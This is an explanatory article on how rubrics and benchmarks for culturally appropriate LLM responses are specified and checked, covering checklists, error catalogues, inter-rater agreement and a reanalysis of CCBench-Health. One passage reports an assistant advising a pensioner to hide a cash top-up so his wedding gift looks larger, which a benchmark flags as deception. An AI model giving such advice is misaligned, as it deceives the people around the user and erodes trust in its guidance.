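# How evaluation rubrics for culturally appropriate LLM responses are specified and validated

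## What is a rubric for culturally appropriate responses?

A rubric is a written set of criteria for marking an open-ended response, often with a weight for each criterion. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and researchers now also use them to mark the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some rubrics test whether a model's answers are culturally appropriate, meaning they fit the norms, knowledge and expectations of the person or community they are for. A norm is a community's shared expectation about how people should behave or speak. Each benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring method) uses its own working definition of cultural appropriateness.

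In an American office, a good email asking a manager for Friday off gets to the point within a line or two. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha et al., 2025) notes that Korean emails to superiors often open with a seasonal greeting or a remark about the weather, and that the language has a system of honorifics that reflects social rank. If a test scores drafts by their resemblance to one ideal email, known as a reference answer, and that email is American, a good Korean email loses marks for its greeting. A Korean reference would only partly solve this, because good Korean emails differ from one another, and a draft could copy the greeting, get the honorifics wrong, and still closely resemble the reference. The paper makes the general point that measures such as accuracy assume a single correct answer and so penalise valid cultural variation.

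### Earlier test formats

Early tests avoided this difficulty by asking for answers short enough to check. One approach gives the model questions from a value survey, such as the World Values Survey, and compares its multiple-choice answers with those of a national population. Oh and colleagues cite evidence that models' survey answers vary as much with irrelevant changes in prompt wording as with changes in the culture the prompt names. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object that surveys sort people by class and education, while people of different classes and education levels share much of what they regard as their culture. For example, Portuguese people of every level of education enjoy fado music. Reproducing a nation's views on authority also doesn't ensure that a model can write a good email to a manager.

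Another approach tests everyday knowledge. The best-known example, *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), uses 500 question templates on food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. It contains 52,600 question-answer pairs for 16 countries and regions in 13 languages. Five local people answered each question, giving up to three answers each. In the short-answer version, a model's response is correct if it matches any of their answers. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are answers from other countries. The most popular answer to a question drew an average of 3.16 votes out of five, so even for short answers, often only a modest majority of local people agree.

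Models can score very differently on the multiple-choice and short-answer versions. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to 33 pairs of language and culture and ran a public competition on it. On the newly collected data, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% on multiple choice and 59.5% on short answers, though the two averages cover somewhat different sets of countries. Recognising a local custom among four options is much easier than producing it. The organisers scored short answers by exact matching after normalising word forms. They avoided measures of similar meaning because "bread" is close in meaning to "croissant" but may be the wrong answer to a question about breakfast. However, exact matching can also reject acceptable answers. When one team had people re-mark its Persian answers, they rated the system 18 percentage points higher than the matching program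 had.

Translating one question for many countries also produces questions that don't fit some of them. Branco and colleagues found an item in BLEnD about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people do not celebrate the holiday. A deeper limitation is that a model may know the facts about a custom but apply them badly. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of short factual questions, therefore treats local knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for cultural alignment.

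Closed formats are still common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks of all kinds and found that 81.3% used exact matching, 17.1% used LLM judges (language models that mark another model's responses) and 13.0% used human ratings. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark for models that handle images and text, relies mainly on multiple-choice and yes-or-no items because an LLM judge may share the cultural biases that the test is meant to expose.

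### The parts and forms of a rubric

People often ask chatbots for long, open-ended text, whose failures are hard to test with quiz questions. *JuICE* (2026) gives the example of a story set in Bangladesh in which the characters meet at a coffee shop, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. The story contains no factual errors, so to grade it, someone has to state what a good answer contains or what a bad one gets wrong.

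In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for LLMs, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria. By "explicit" they mean put into words, though the term has other senses in work on culture. They add that the criteria should be clearly organised and divide into independent units that different markers can check separately.

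A benchmark of this kind has four parts: a prompt, a rubric, a grader, and a rule that turns the grader's marks into a score. In the health benchmark from *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026), the prompt is a real health question that follows a simulated conversation with hints about the user's norms. The rubric is a checklist with one recommendation for each norm that the simulated user follows or avoids. GPT-5.2 writes the checklist and grades responses against it. The basic score is the share of recommendations that a response satisfies.

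The same marks can produce different overall scores depending on how a benchmark combines them. When GPT-5.2 was the model under test and could see the conversation, it adapted to users' norms 28.7% of the time overall. The benchmark's main score, however, is the harmonic mean of the model's rates for norms the user follows (6.5%) and norms the user avoids (51.7%). That score is 11.5%, because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure.

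Rubrics for cultural fit come in three main forms. Applied to the Korean email, with invented results, they look like this:

| Form | What the marker does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| General rating scale | Judges the whole draft for a quality such as politeness | 4 out of 5 |
| Question-specific checklist | Checks for a seasonal greeting, suitable honorifics and the date requested | 2 of 3 criteria met |
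| Error catalogue | Highlights a pleasantry translated word for word from English and labels it an error of tone | 1 error, medium severity |

A general rating scale is easy to write because it works for any prompt, but a low score can have many causes. In an episode from *CultureConverse* (2026), a man on a small pension in Medan, Indonesia, asks how much cash to give at a Batak church wedding. The assistant suggests sensible local amounts, then advises a hidden top-up so that the public total looks larger. The episode averaged 2.67 on the general 3H scale (helpful, honest, harmless). That average doesn't show what went wrong, but the benchmark also has "tripwires" for specific violations, and the advice triggered the one for deception. Scores from raters in different cultures also may not be comparable. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the midpoint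 while Americans readily gave high scores.

A checklist is a series of yes-or-no questions written for one particular prompt, used instead of a general judgement of how good the response is. Chen and colleagues call this form atomic and place HealthBench, a medical benchmark, in the same class. OpenAI's IndQA, on Indian languages and culture, also attaches criteria to each question. The wording of a criterion determines how much the marker must know. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replacing "Mentions the capital of Canada" with "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa", so that the marker doesn't have to supply the fact. The paper's rubrics also include criteria with negative weights for errors. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and their colleagues all work at Perle AI, which sells data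 labelling.

With an error catalogue, the marker highlights what is wrong in a response. In *JuICE*, native speakers from four countries marked passages they found culturally or linguistically wrong, explained each error and graded its severity. A second native speaker had to confirm each error, and the final set contains 7,470 errors in 1,050 responses. A model then sorted the errors into categories, which range from thin errors, such as inaccuracies that anyone can look up, to thick errors, such as a wrong connotation. For example, one response described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but an Indonesian reader would associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Highlighting catches errors that no checklist author foresaw, but it gives no credit for what a response does well, and omissions are awkward to mark because there is no text to highlight.

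### What stands in for "culture"

All of this assumes that test-makers know whose culture a response should fit. In practice, they usually define that culture by country or language. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers instead used stand-ins, which the survey calls proxies. Some proxies are demographic (37 papers used region, 35 used language and 17 used both). Others concern subject matter, such as food or etiquette, and a single study can combine the two kinds, for example by asking about festivals in one country. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers and found that the makers of cultural datasets still rely more on such proxies than on established frameworks from social science.

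Country and language are both coarse stand-ins for culture. North and South Korea share a language, yet Myung and colleagues found a gap of 31.6 percentage points between GPT-4's scores on South and North Korean questions. Customs also vary within a country. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) put everyday questions to five people in each of five Indian regions. For 132 questions, at least four of the five people agreed within every region, but only 52 of those questions (39.4%) had the same answer across all five regions. The usual gift for new parents was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South and clothes in the East and West. A criterion that accepts only one gift for all of India would mark down answers that are correct in much of the country.

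*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 cultural benchmarks and criticises the practice of equating countries with cultures and treating individual annotators as representatives of a whole culture. Test-makers often accept this criticism. Ousidhoum and colleagues say they used national borders because this made annotation feasible. That is a fair reason, but it means their scores can only support claims about typical answers within a country.

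### Agreement between markers

Agreement statistics measure how closely two people agree when they mark the same responses. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) explains the usual ones with an example in which two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. The example's numbers also work for two local experts, A and C, who check 20 responses for a cultural error.

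| | C finds an error | C finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A finds an error** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **A finds none** | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| **Total** | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two give the same label: (6 + 11) / 20 = 0.85. Some of that would arise by luck. Expert A finds errors in 30% of responses and C in 45%, so if each handed out labels at random at those rates, they would agree with probability 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Cohen's kappa measures how far the pair got from chance towards perfect agreement:

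κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level.

The correction for chance matters most when one label is rare. Suppose both experts find an error in one response, A alone finds one in another, C alone finds errors in two more, and neither finds any in the remaining 16. Raw agreement is still 0.85, but chance agreement is now 0.78, and kappa drops to 0.32. Raw agreement is therefore hard to judge by itself. Varadarajan and colleagues report 74% raw agreement between human annotators, but two annotators who each rejected 85% of items at random would agree about as often.

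Verbal labels for kappa add little because they vary between scales. A kappa of 0.32 is "fair" on a common scale used in *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, but "poor" on the scale in *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography*. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* also calls the categories of the scale it uses arbitrary.

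Rating scales need a version of kappa that distinguishes small disagreements from large ones. Suppose two raters score ten responses from 1 to 3, each giving three 1s, four 2s and three 3s, and they disagree on two responses. Ordinary kappa is 0.70 whether they differ by one point or two on those responses. Weighted kappa penalizes two-point differences more. If the penalty is proportional to the difference, weighted kappa is 0.76 when both disagreements are one point and 0.52 when both are two points.

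Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, calculated from everyone's pooled labels. Experts A and C produced 40 labels, 15 of which record an error. Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × (15/40) × (25/39) = 0.48. The experts differed on 0.15 of the responses, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.48 = 0.69. Alpha matches kappa here, but it also works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits projects where each person marks only some of the responses.

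Researchers usually report precision and recall when one marker's labels serve as the standard, as when they test an LLM judge against local experts. If A is the standard and C is the judge, precision is the share of errors marked by C that A also marked (6 of 9, or 0.67), and recall is the share of errors marked by A that C also marked (6 of 6, or 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.80. Judges with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of mistakes. In *JuICE*, Gemma 4 31B (F1 0.43) missed more errors, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.34, while Gemini 3 Flash (F1 0.46) raised more false alarms, with a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58.

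### Reliability and validity

A rubric is reliable if repeated marking gives the same result, and valid if that result measures what the rubric's makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to represent. They found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed presented any evidence of it.

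Agreement statistics measure how consistently raters judge. Two raters used to English business writing might both strike out the seasonal greeting in every Korean email as padding, and they would agree perfectly and be wrong each time. In a study by Madhusudan and colleagues, two annotators checked whether at least four of the five people from a region had given equivalent answers, and their kappa was a perfect 1. That is good evidence that they read the answers consistently, but kappa cannot show whether five people recruited online can speak for South India.

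## What do "explicit" and "implicit" mean in these rubrics?

Many benchmark makers label their prompts or criteria "explicit" or "implicit", and several report that models or judges do worse on the implicit kind. Researchers use the two words for at least four different things, so these results are hard to interpret without knowing which meaning is intended.

| What the label describes | Explicit | Implicit | What the implicit items test |
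|---|---|---|---|
| The context in the prompt | The prompt states the user's culture or norms (stated context) | The model has to work them out from cues (inferred context) | The model's inference |
| The source of a criterion | The prompt asked for the content (requested content) | A local reader would expect it without asking (expected content) | The model's initiative |
| The wording of a criterion | The text holds everything needed to mark it (self-contained) | The marker has to know the culture (knowledge-dependent) | The marker's knowledge |
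| The standard for a pass | The response must say the point outright | The response may convey it through tone or implication | The model's style, and how the marker reads it |

Chen and colleagues use "explicit" to mean "put into words". Every criterion in a written rubric is explicit in that sense, so this definition doesn't distinguish one criterion from another.

### One request, several labels

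*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) includes a short sample rubric for the request "Write a professional email declining a meeting." It gives two points for declining and proposing another time, two for a greeting and sign-off, and one for avoiding negative or insulting language. The request mentions neither another time nor a greeting, so most of the points are for content that a reader would merely expect. The rubric also does not specify which country's office the email is for.

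In a cultural example, an employee might write to a chatbot in Korean: "My manager has invited me to dinner on Friday. Please write a polite email saying that I can't come." The language is the only cue to the culture. A second version of the prompt adds "I work for a company in Seoul." The same four criteria, invented for this example, could apply to either version. In the table, "yes" means explicit in that column's sense and "no" means implicit.

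| Criterion | Did the prompt ask for it? | Can an outsider who reads Korean mark it from the text? | Must the email say it outright? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the writer can't come on Friday | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is polite enough for a Korean manager | Yes | No | No |
| Opens with a remark about the season or the weather | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shows that the writer would have liked to come | No | Yes | No |

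The criteria on politeness and on the opening remark have opposite labels in every column. The employee asked for politeness, but judging it requires knowledge of Korean offices and depends on the wording of the whole email. Nobody asked for the remark about the season, though any reader of Korean can see whether it is there. Whether context is stated or inferred depends only on the prompt, so all four criteria are labeled "inferred" in the first version and "stated" in the second.

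A model may leave out the seasonal remark because it didn't infer that the email was for a Korean workplace, because it lacks knowledge of the custom, or because it doesn't apply the custom unless asked. If the remark appears once the prompt mentions Seoul, the model had failed to infer the setting. If it appears only when the employee asks for a suitable opening, the model had the knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted. A low politeness score is harder to explain, because it may also result from a marker not knowing what a Korean manager expects.

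Small edits can change the labels. If the employee adds "open with a remark about the season", the prompt now includes a norm, and the third criterion changes from expected to requested content even though its wording stays the same. A rubric writer could also replace "polite enough for a Korean manager" with "addresses the manager by job title with the honorific ending *-nim*". That makes the criterion self-contained but narrower, since an email can use the right ending and still be rude.

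### Stated and inferred context

In Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, the two words describe the prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. They call the difference between such conditions the explicit–implicit localization gap and define it, in simplified notation, as:

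gap = P(local answer | English question + "I live in [country]") − P(local answer | translated question alone)

They tested seven models, all from 2024, on questions with two answer options. The gap was above 10 percentage points for most models and reached 68 points for Aya-8b in Bengali.

The first question in the formula is in English and the second is in the local language, so the gap between them reflects both cultural inference and language proficiency. A model with poor Bengali will do worse on the second question even if it has correctly inferred the culture. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two effects across about 80 models and 13 locales by asking both culture-specific and culture-neutral questions in English and in the local language. In nearly all settings, the local language gave models better access to local knowledge, but their weaker command of the language often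 hid this advantage.

Researchers also draw the line between a statement and a cue in different places. Veselovsky and colleagues found that adding a single culture-specific word to the prompt, such as the name of a local dish or currency, greatly reduced the gap. They describe such words as a subtle form of explicit context. Varadarajan and colleagues deleted sentences such as "I am from [country]" from CCBench's simulated conversations but kept "I eat halal food" as an implicit cue. Their explicit condition lists the user's norms in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts.

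CCBench also uses "implicit" to describe a type of norm. Its "implicit or communication" norms, such as reluctance to discuss reproductive health, show only in how the simulated user talks, while the user directly states practice norms, such as deferring to elders. A user can therefore state a practice norm explicitly in a conversation that belongs to the benchmark's implicit condition.

The subject matter also varies. *Location Not Found* (2026) tests what it calls implicit localization only for facts, not for values or moral norms. A model that correctly infers which country a factual question concerns may still misjudge how a patient wants to discuss a diagnosis.

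### Requested and expected content

General-purpose rubric benchmarks usually label each criterion explicit or implicit by comparing it with the prompt. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,593 criteria for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Its explicit criteria check the points that the prompt asks for, while its implicit criteria cover what "a well-informed person would expect, even if not directly asked", such as a mention of side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment.

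Two later benchmarks use the words in the same way. In *RubricBench* (2026), explicit constraints appear word for word in the instruction, and annotators infer implicit requirements from the task, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for the elderly. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent benchmark with tasks in Chinese and English, gives each of 4,014 criteria a "necessity" label, which is explicit if the query states the requirement and implicit if the task reasonably implies it.

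These definitions work well when most people would expect the same things. A cultural benchmark tests whether responses meet expectations that differ between cultures, so it matters who the "well-informed person" is. The experts who wrote the *ResearchRubrics* criteria had strong STEM backgrounds and chose domains they knew. For the Korean email, the relevant expert is someone who has worked in a Korean office. An American rubric writer might not think of the seasonal remark, and the rubric would then have no criterion for it, explicit or implicit.

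*EvalAgent* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms differently. Its system searches the web for writing advice and turns it into criteria. A criterion is implicit if the user didn't state it but it is desirable and specific to the prompt. Unstated requirements that are extremely obvious, such as staying on topic, count as explicit. Under the *LifeSearch* definition they would be implicit, because the query doesn't state them. The *EvalAgent* rule is awkward for cultural work because what is obvious depends on the reader. A seasonal greeting may be obvious to a Korean office worker but surprising to an American one, so the label could depend on who applies the criterion.

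Wadhwa and colleagues also measure implicitness automatically, as one minus the share of words that a criterion has in common with the prompt. Criteria that a model produced by splitting the instruction into parts scored 0.50, human-written criteria scored 0.81, and criteria drawn from web advice scored 0.88. The order is sensible, but the measure is rough, since criteria that restate the instruction still scored 0.50. It would fail on a Korean prompt with an English rubric, because almost no words would overlap and every criterion would look implicit.

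In the best-known result for expected content, *ResearchRubrics* reports that implicit criteria and criteria on synthesis (combining information from several sources) together made up 45–50% of all failures. Its discussion later gives the same range for implicit criteria alone. Sharma and colleagues calculated these figures by dividing a category's failed criteria in each task by all failed criteria in that task, then averaging over the tasks that contain the category. This share depends on how many criteria of each kind the rubric has. If a task has 12 expected-content criteria and 4 requested-content ones, and a model fails half of each, expected content accounts for 6 of the 8 failures, or 75%, although the model was equally likely to fail either kind.

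Most of the implicit failures in *ResearchRubrics* were on optional criteria, which have weights between −3 and 3, while mandatory criteria have weights of ±4 or ±5. Sharma and colleagues conclude that current systems meet basic unstated expectations but miss finer ones. That pattern may not hold for culture, where an unstated expectation can be essential. For example, an email to a Korean manager fails its main purpose if it lacks honorifics. *LifeSearch* allows for such cases by recording necessity and weight separately, so a criterion can be both implicit and heavily weighted.

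### Self-contained and knowledge-dependent criteria

*Chasing the Tail* (2025), which concerns rubrics for training models, tells rubric writers to include in each criterion all the information needed to mark it. Its example is the Canadian capital criterion that Abdoli and colleagues later adapted for their study of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) similarly says that people and automated judges should be able to assess each item without domain-specific knowledge. When a question has several right answers, Abdoli and colleagues ask writers to list them. For example, the criterion "Names a Nobel Prize winner in Physics in 2023" should also list all three winners.

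Abdoli and colleagues then apply the idea to culture. They call a criterion culturally implicit if it encodes native-speaker knowledge, and they argue that no judge can mark it fairly until its text spells that knowledge out. The label does not measure how hard the criterion is for the model under test, which never sees the rubric. Adding "Ottawa" to a criterion helps the judge but does not change the model's task. *LifeSearch* shows that whether a criterion spells out the needed knowledge is separate from whether the prompt asked for the content, because Wang and colleagues require every criterion to be self-contained, whatever its necessity label.

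The Arabic study describes a prompt that asks what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes. One criterion requires the answer to explain that the names come from the colours of the notes. The prompt didn't ask for an explanation, so this criterion would be implicit under the definition in *ResearchRubrics*. Abdoli and colleagues tag it explicit, which makes sense if the tag is about the marker's knowledge, because the criterion gives the marker the origin of the names.

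Only one of the rubric's 11 criteria is tagged implicit, and it requires authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing. It would also be the hardest to make self-contained. A rubric writer could list acceptable phrases, but then a response would lose marks for using a natural phrase that isn't on the list. Some cultural criteria will probably always need a grader who knows the community.

### Saying it outright or conveying it

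*Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, defines "explicitness" as whether the response must state the target explicitly or may convey it implicitly. The implicit tag on the dialect criterion would fit this definition equally well, because a response shows authentic dialect by using it, without needing to announce it. The study comes from the same company as the Arabic one, Perle AI, and shares two lead authors with it, but the written definition has changed from what the marker knows to what the response must say.

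One of the Saudi prompts concerns a phrase that literally means "may God whiten your face" and expresses thanks and high praise. A rubric could require the response to say that the phrase is a compliment, or it could accept a response that only uses the phrase correctly in a thank-you message. Both versions test the same knowledge, but the first also requires the model to state it.

In general-purpose tools, the instructions to the LLM judge often determine, for all criteria at once, whether an implied point counts. The default instructions in *Autorubric*, an open-source grading tool (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), let a response satisfy a criterion "implicitly through context, tone, or logical implication". In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), the judge may pass a response only if it "clearly and completely satisfies the criterion", and partial satisfaction counts as a fail. The judge must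 also look at meaning rather than keywords, so an implied point could still pass, but less easily.

This could decide whether the Korean email passes. A draft might say, "Friday is my father's seventieth birthday, and the whole family is coming." Most readers would understand that the writer can't come, though the draft never says so. The *Autorubric* instructions clearly allow a pass, while a judge following the stricter prompt might record a fail. Where a direct refusal sounds rude, a rubric that requires one would give the more appropriate email a lower mark.

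### Why gaps from different papers don't compare

A reported gap between explicit and implicit items can therefore reflect a property of the models, the rubrics or the judges. Veselovsky and colleagues measure how much better a model answers when the prompt states the country. Sharma and colleagues measure what share of failures falls under each kind of criterion. Abdoli and colleagues name implicit cultural reasoning as the main weakness of automated judges, because the judges' scores differed from human experts' scores by 1.83 to 4.78 percentage points more on cultural prompts than on linguistic ones. But this result compares whole prompts, and both kinds of prompt can have criteria tagged explicit or implicit. Abdoli and colleagues leave comparing explicit and implicit criteria to future work.

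Comparing these numbers would not reveal which problem is larger, even in the same unit. The problems also need different remedies. Adding "I live in Seoul" to a prompt may help the model but does not help a judge who has never worked in Korea. Adding the missing knowledge to a criterion may bring judges closer to local experts but does not change the model's answer.

Two papers that use "explicit" and "implicit" in the same sense can still be hard to compare. Veselovsky and colleagues ask the same questions in both conditions, so the difficulty is largely the same, apart from the change of language. In *ResearchRubrics*, the explicit and implicit criteria check different content, and the implicit ones may cover harder material. A fairer test of initiative would keep one criterion fixed and vary only whether the prompt asks for it, as with the remark about the season. A test of the judges'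 knowledge would give them the same responses with two wordings of the same criterion, one with the cultural fact and one without it.

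## What happens when a model must infer the user's culture?

People who ask a chatbot for health advice seldom state their cultural norms. CCBench-Health, by Varadarajan and colleagues, tests whether a model can infer those norms from earlier conversations and use them in its answer. This is inferred context, one of the four senses of "implicit". One of the benchmark's conditions states the norms outright, so comparing it with the others also shows how much of a low score comes from failed inference.

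### How CCBench-Health builds its users

The norms come from Mosaica, a knowledge base that experts compiled from interviews with the communities it covers. The researchers used a Gemini model to extract norms from Mosaica's health profiles of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese) and then checked the results by hand. Each culture has 13 to 20 norms, and each norm rests on one or more values. For example, the Afghan norm that a person may leave medical decisions to a husband or father rests on family duty and religious adherence.

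The simulated users, called personas, differ in the values they hold. For each value v, a random draw sets A(v) to +1 if the persona holds it and −1 if not. The persona's position on a norm N is the average over that norm's values:

μ(N) = (sum of A(v) over the values behind N) / (number of those values)

The persona follows the norm if μ is above 0, avoids it if μ is below 0, and is neutral if μ is 0.

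A devout Afghan woman who cares little for family duty is neutral on the norm about medical decisions, because her two values average (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The benchmark therefore has no criterion for that norm, and a reply that told her to ask her husband first would neither gain nor lose marks. If she also valued family duty, the average, μ, would be 1, and a good reply would allow for her relatives' involvement. If she held neither value, μ would be −1, and a good reply would address her alone. The norm of fasting during Ramadan depends only on religious adherence, so she follows it whether or not she values family duty.

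A norm with two values comes out neutral half the time. All 19 Māori norms have two values, and the average Māori persona is neutral on 10. Many of the Chinese norms have only one value, and the average Chinese persona is neutral on 4.3 out of 20. A response to a Chinese persona is therefore graded on about 16 criteria, and a response to a Māori persona on about 9. The random draw also means that about half the personas reject any given value, whatever the real share is in Afghanistan or Nepal. This helps catch stereotyping but means the scores don't estimate how well a model would serve a typical patient.

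Each of the six cultures has ten personas. GPT-5.2 wrote 18 conversations between each persona and an assistant. Fifteen open with real messages from WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT logs, and three open with a question about health or daily life, because ordinary messages rarely reveal health norms. In one conversation, the persona keeps saying "yes" to show that she is listening, not that she agrees. A filter removed direct statements of identity but not remarks about staying in a country, since people can live somewhere without identifying with its culture.

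Each persona then asks 52 questions taken from online health forums, which makes 3,120 cases. A typical recommendation on the checklist is to move a dose of medicine to after sunset during Ramadan. GPT-5.2 wrote the conversations and the checklists, marked the answers, and was one of the five models tested.

### Results with and without the cues

The researchers ran each model in four conditions. The table gives GPT-5.2's results. The follow rate is the share of recommendations met for norms the persona follows, and the avoid rate is the share met for norms the persona avoids.

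| What the model receives | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | .035 | .473 | .065 |
| The question and the conversations | .065 | .517 | .115 |
| The same, with an instruction to reason about cultural cues first | .103 | .525 | .172 |
| The question and a list of the persona's norms | .222 | .509 | .309 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the rates F and A, 2FA/(F + A). The paper prints .036 in the first row, but the rates in that row give 2 × .035 × .473 / .508 = .065. The printed scores of the other four models in that condition are also lower than their rates imply. This error makes the conversations seem to triple GPT-5.2's score, when they less than double it.

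When the norms are stated, the model no longer has to infer them, and GPT-5.2's follow rate rises from .065 to .222. It still fails to follow 78% of those recommendations. Stating the norms removes .157 of the original .935 shortfall, or about a sixth, so something other than inference must explain the rest. A model may have the information that a patient fasts and still not use it when asked about a rash. The checklist may also require more than one good answer can include, since a reply that met 16 separate recommendations could be long and strange. Varadarajan and colleagues call the stated-norms condition a theoretical upper bound, but it limits only what better inference could add. If health workers from each community answered some of the questions, their scores would show how high a good answer can score.

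GPT-5.2 met 47.3% of the "avoid" recommendations when it saw only the question, and adding the conversations raised that by only 4.4 points. A model with no information about the user has no stereotype to resist, so the paper's label for the avoid rate, "stereotype resistance", doesn't describe this result. The model meets these recommendations because ordinary English-language health advice doesn't mention hot and cold foods or a husband's permission, and many personas want advice that leaves them out. The researchers make this point in their conclusion. The judge's instructions also allow credit for responses that don't mention culture. In one of their examples, "take your medication after you eat in the evening" passes as respecting the Ramadan fast. A model could give that advice by coincidence, which may be why the follow rate isn't zero in the first row.

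Subtracting the first row, where the model has seen no cues, gives a better measure of adaptation. The conversations add 3.0 points to the follow rate and 4.4 to the avoid rate, so GPT-5.2 made slightly more use of them for norms that people avoid. The list of norms adds 18.7 points to the follow rate and 3.6 to the avoid rate. Almost all of the wide gap between following and avoiding, which the paper presents as a main finding, is already present in the first row.

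The same baseline may explain why the paper found that models adapt less to personas who follow more of their culture's norms. Suppose one persona follows eight norms and avoids two, and another follows two and avoids eight. At GPT-5.2's rates of .065 for followed norms and .517 for avoided ones, the first would score about .16 overall and the second about .43, even if the model treated every norm of each kind alike. The difference between the two rates is therefore enough to produce the trend, which the paper interprets as a sign that models treat strongly traditional users as outliers.

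Listing the norms made some models worse at avoiding them. DeepSeek-R1's avoid rate fell from .460 with the conversations to .277 with the list, and Llama's fell from .379 to .255. Both models scored higher with no information than with the list. Perhaps listing a norm leads a model to bring it up, even when the list marks it as one to avoid. The fifth model, Qwen 3.5, often produced long reasoning and no answer when given extra context, so its low scores there are weak evidence of how it handles culture.

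The paper's abstract reports that even the best models give culturally appropriate responses only 20–30% of the time. The underlying figure is a share of recommendations (.287 for GPT-5.2 with the conversations), not of responses.

### How far the marks can be trusted

All these rates depend on GPT-5.2's marking. To check it, two people marked 50 responses for whether they matched the persona's preference. The two people agreed with each other on 74% of them. The judge agreed with the first person on 64% and with the second on 62%. The paper doesn't report kappa for this check, but if each marker passed half the responses, chance agreement would be .50 and the kappas would be as follows:

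| Pair | Raw agreement | Kappa if markers pass half | Kappa if markers pass 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and person 2 | 74% | .48 | .37 |
| Judge and person 1 | 64% | .28 | .13 |
| Judge and person 2 | 62% | .24 | .08 |

An even split is a generous assumption. GPT-5.2's responses passed about 29% of recommendations in the main experiment, and if the markers passed responses at that rate, chance agreement would be .59 and the kappas would drop to those in the last column. Also, with only 50 judgments, an agreement of 64% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the true figure could be close to the 50% expected by chance on evenly split labels.

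Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that the checklist is a "robust proxy for human-perceived cultural competence", but these numbers don't support "robust". Two people applying the same definition often disagreed, and the judge agreed with either of them less than they agreed with each other. The markers were also comparing responses with a persona's listed preference, which is a narrower task than judging how an Afghan or Nepali patient would see the response.

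The check on the conversations had better results. The two annotators judged whether the persona followed or avoided a given norm in 50 sessions. In the sessions where the norm came up, they always agreed with each other, and GPT-5.2 agreed with them 79% and 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.6 in both cases. This is fair evidence that the conversations contain the cues, but the evidence that the judge can tell whether a response used them is much weaker.

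Comparisons between the four conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves, because the same judge marked the answers in all four. A rise from .035 to .222 is unlikely to be noise. But models probably name customs more often when the prompt lists them, so a judge that favours answers naming a custom would exaggerate the rise.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

An older benchmark separates the steps differently. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, wrote 2,633 short scenes based on etiquette norms from 75 countries. Two of them also worked on CCBench. In one scene a dinner guest finishes everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal, and the model has to say whether this is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The scene itself never mentions a place. The model gets one of three kinds of context with it:

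- the country alone, here Egypt
- the country and a broad value, here appreciation of the host's effort
- the rule itself, here that guests should leave a little food to signify abundance

In *NormAd*, a model given only the country has to know the custom, while a model given the rule only has to apply it. The model never has to infer where the scene takes place, so *NormAd* tests knowledge and reasoning about stated context, whereas CCBench-Health also tests inference.

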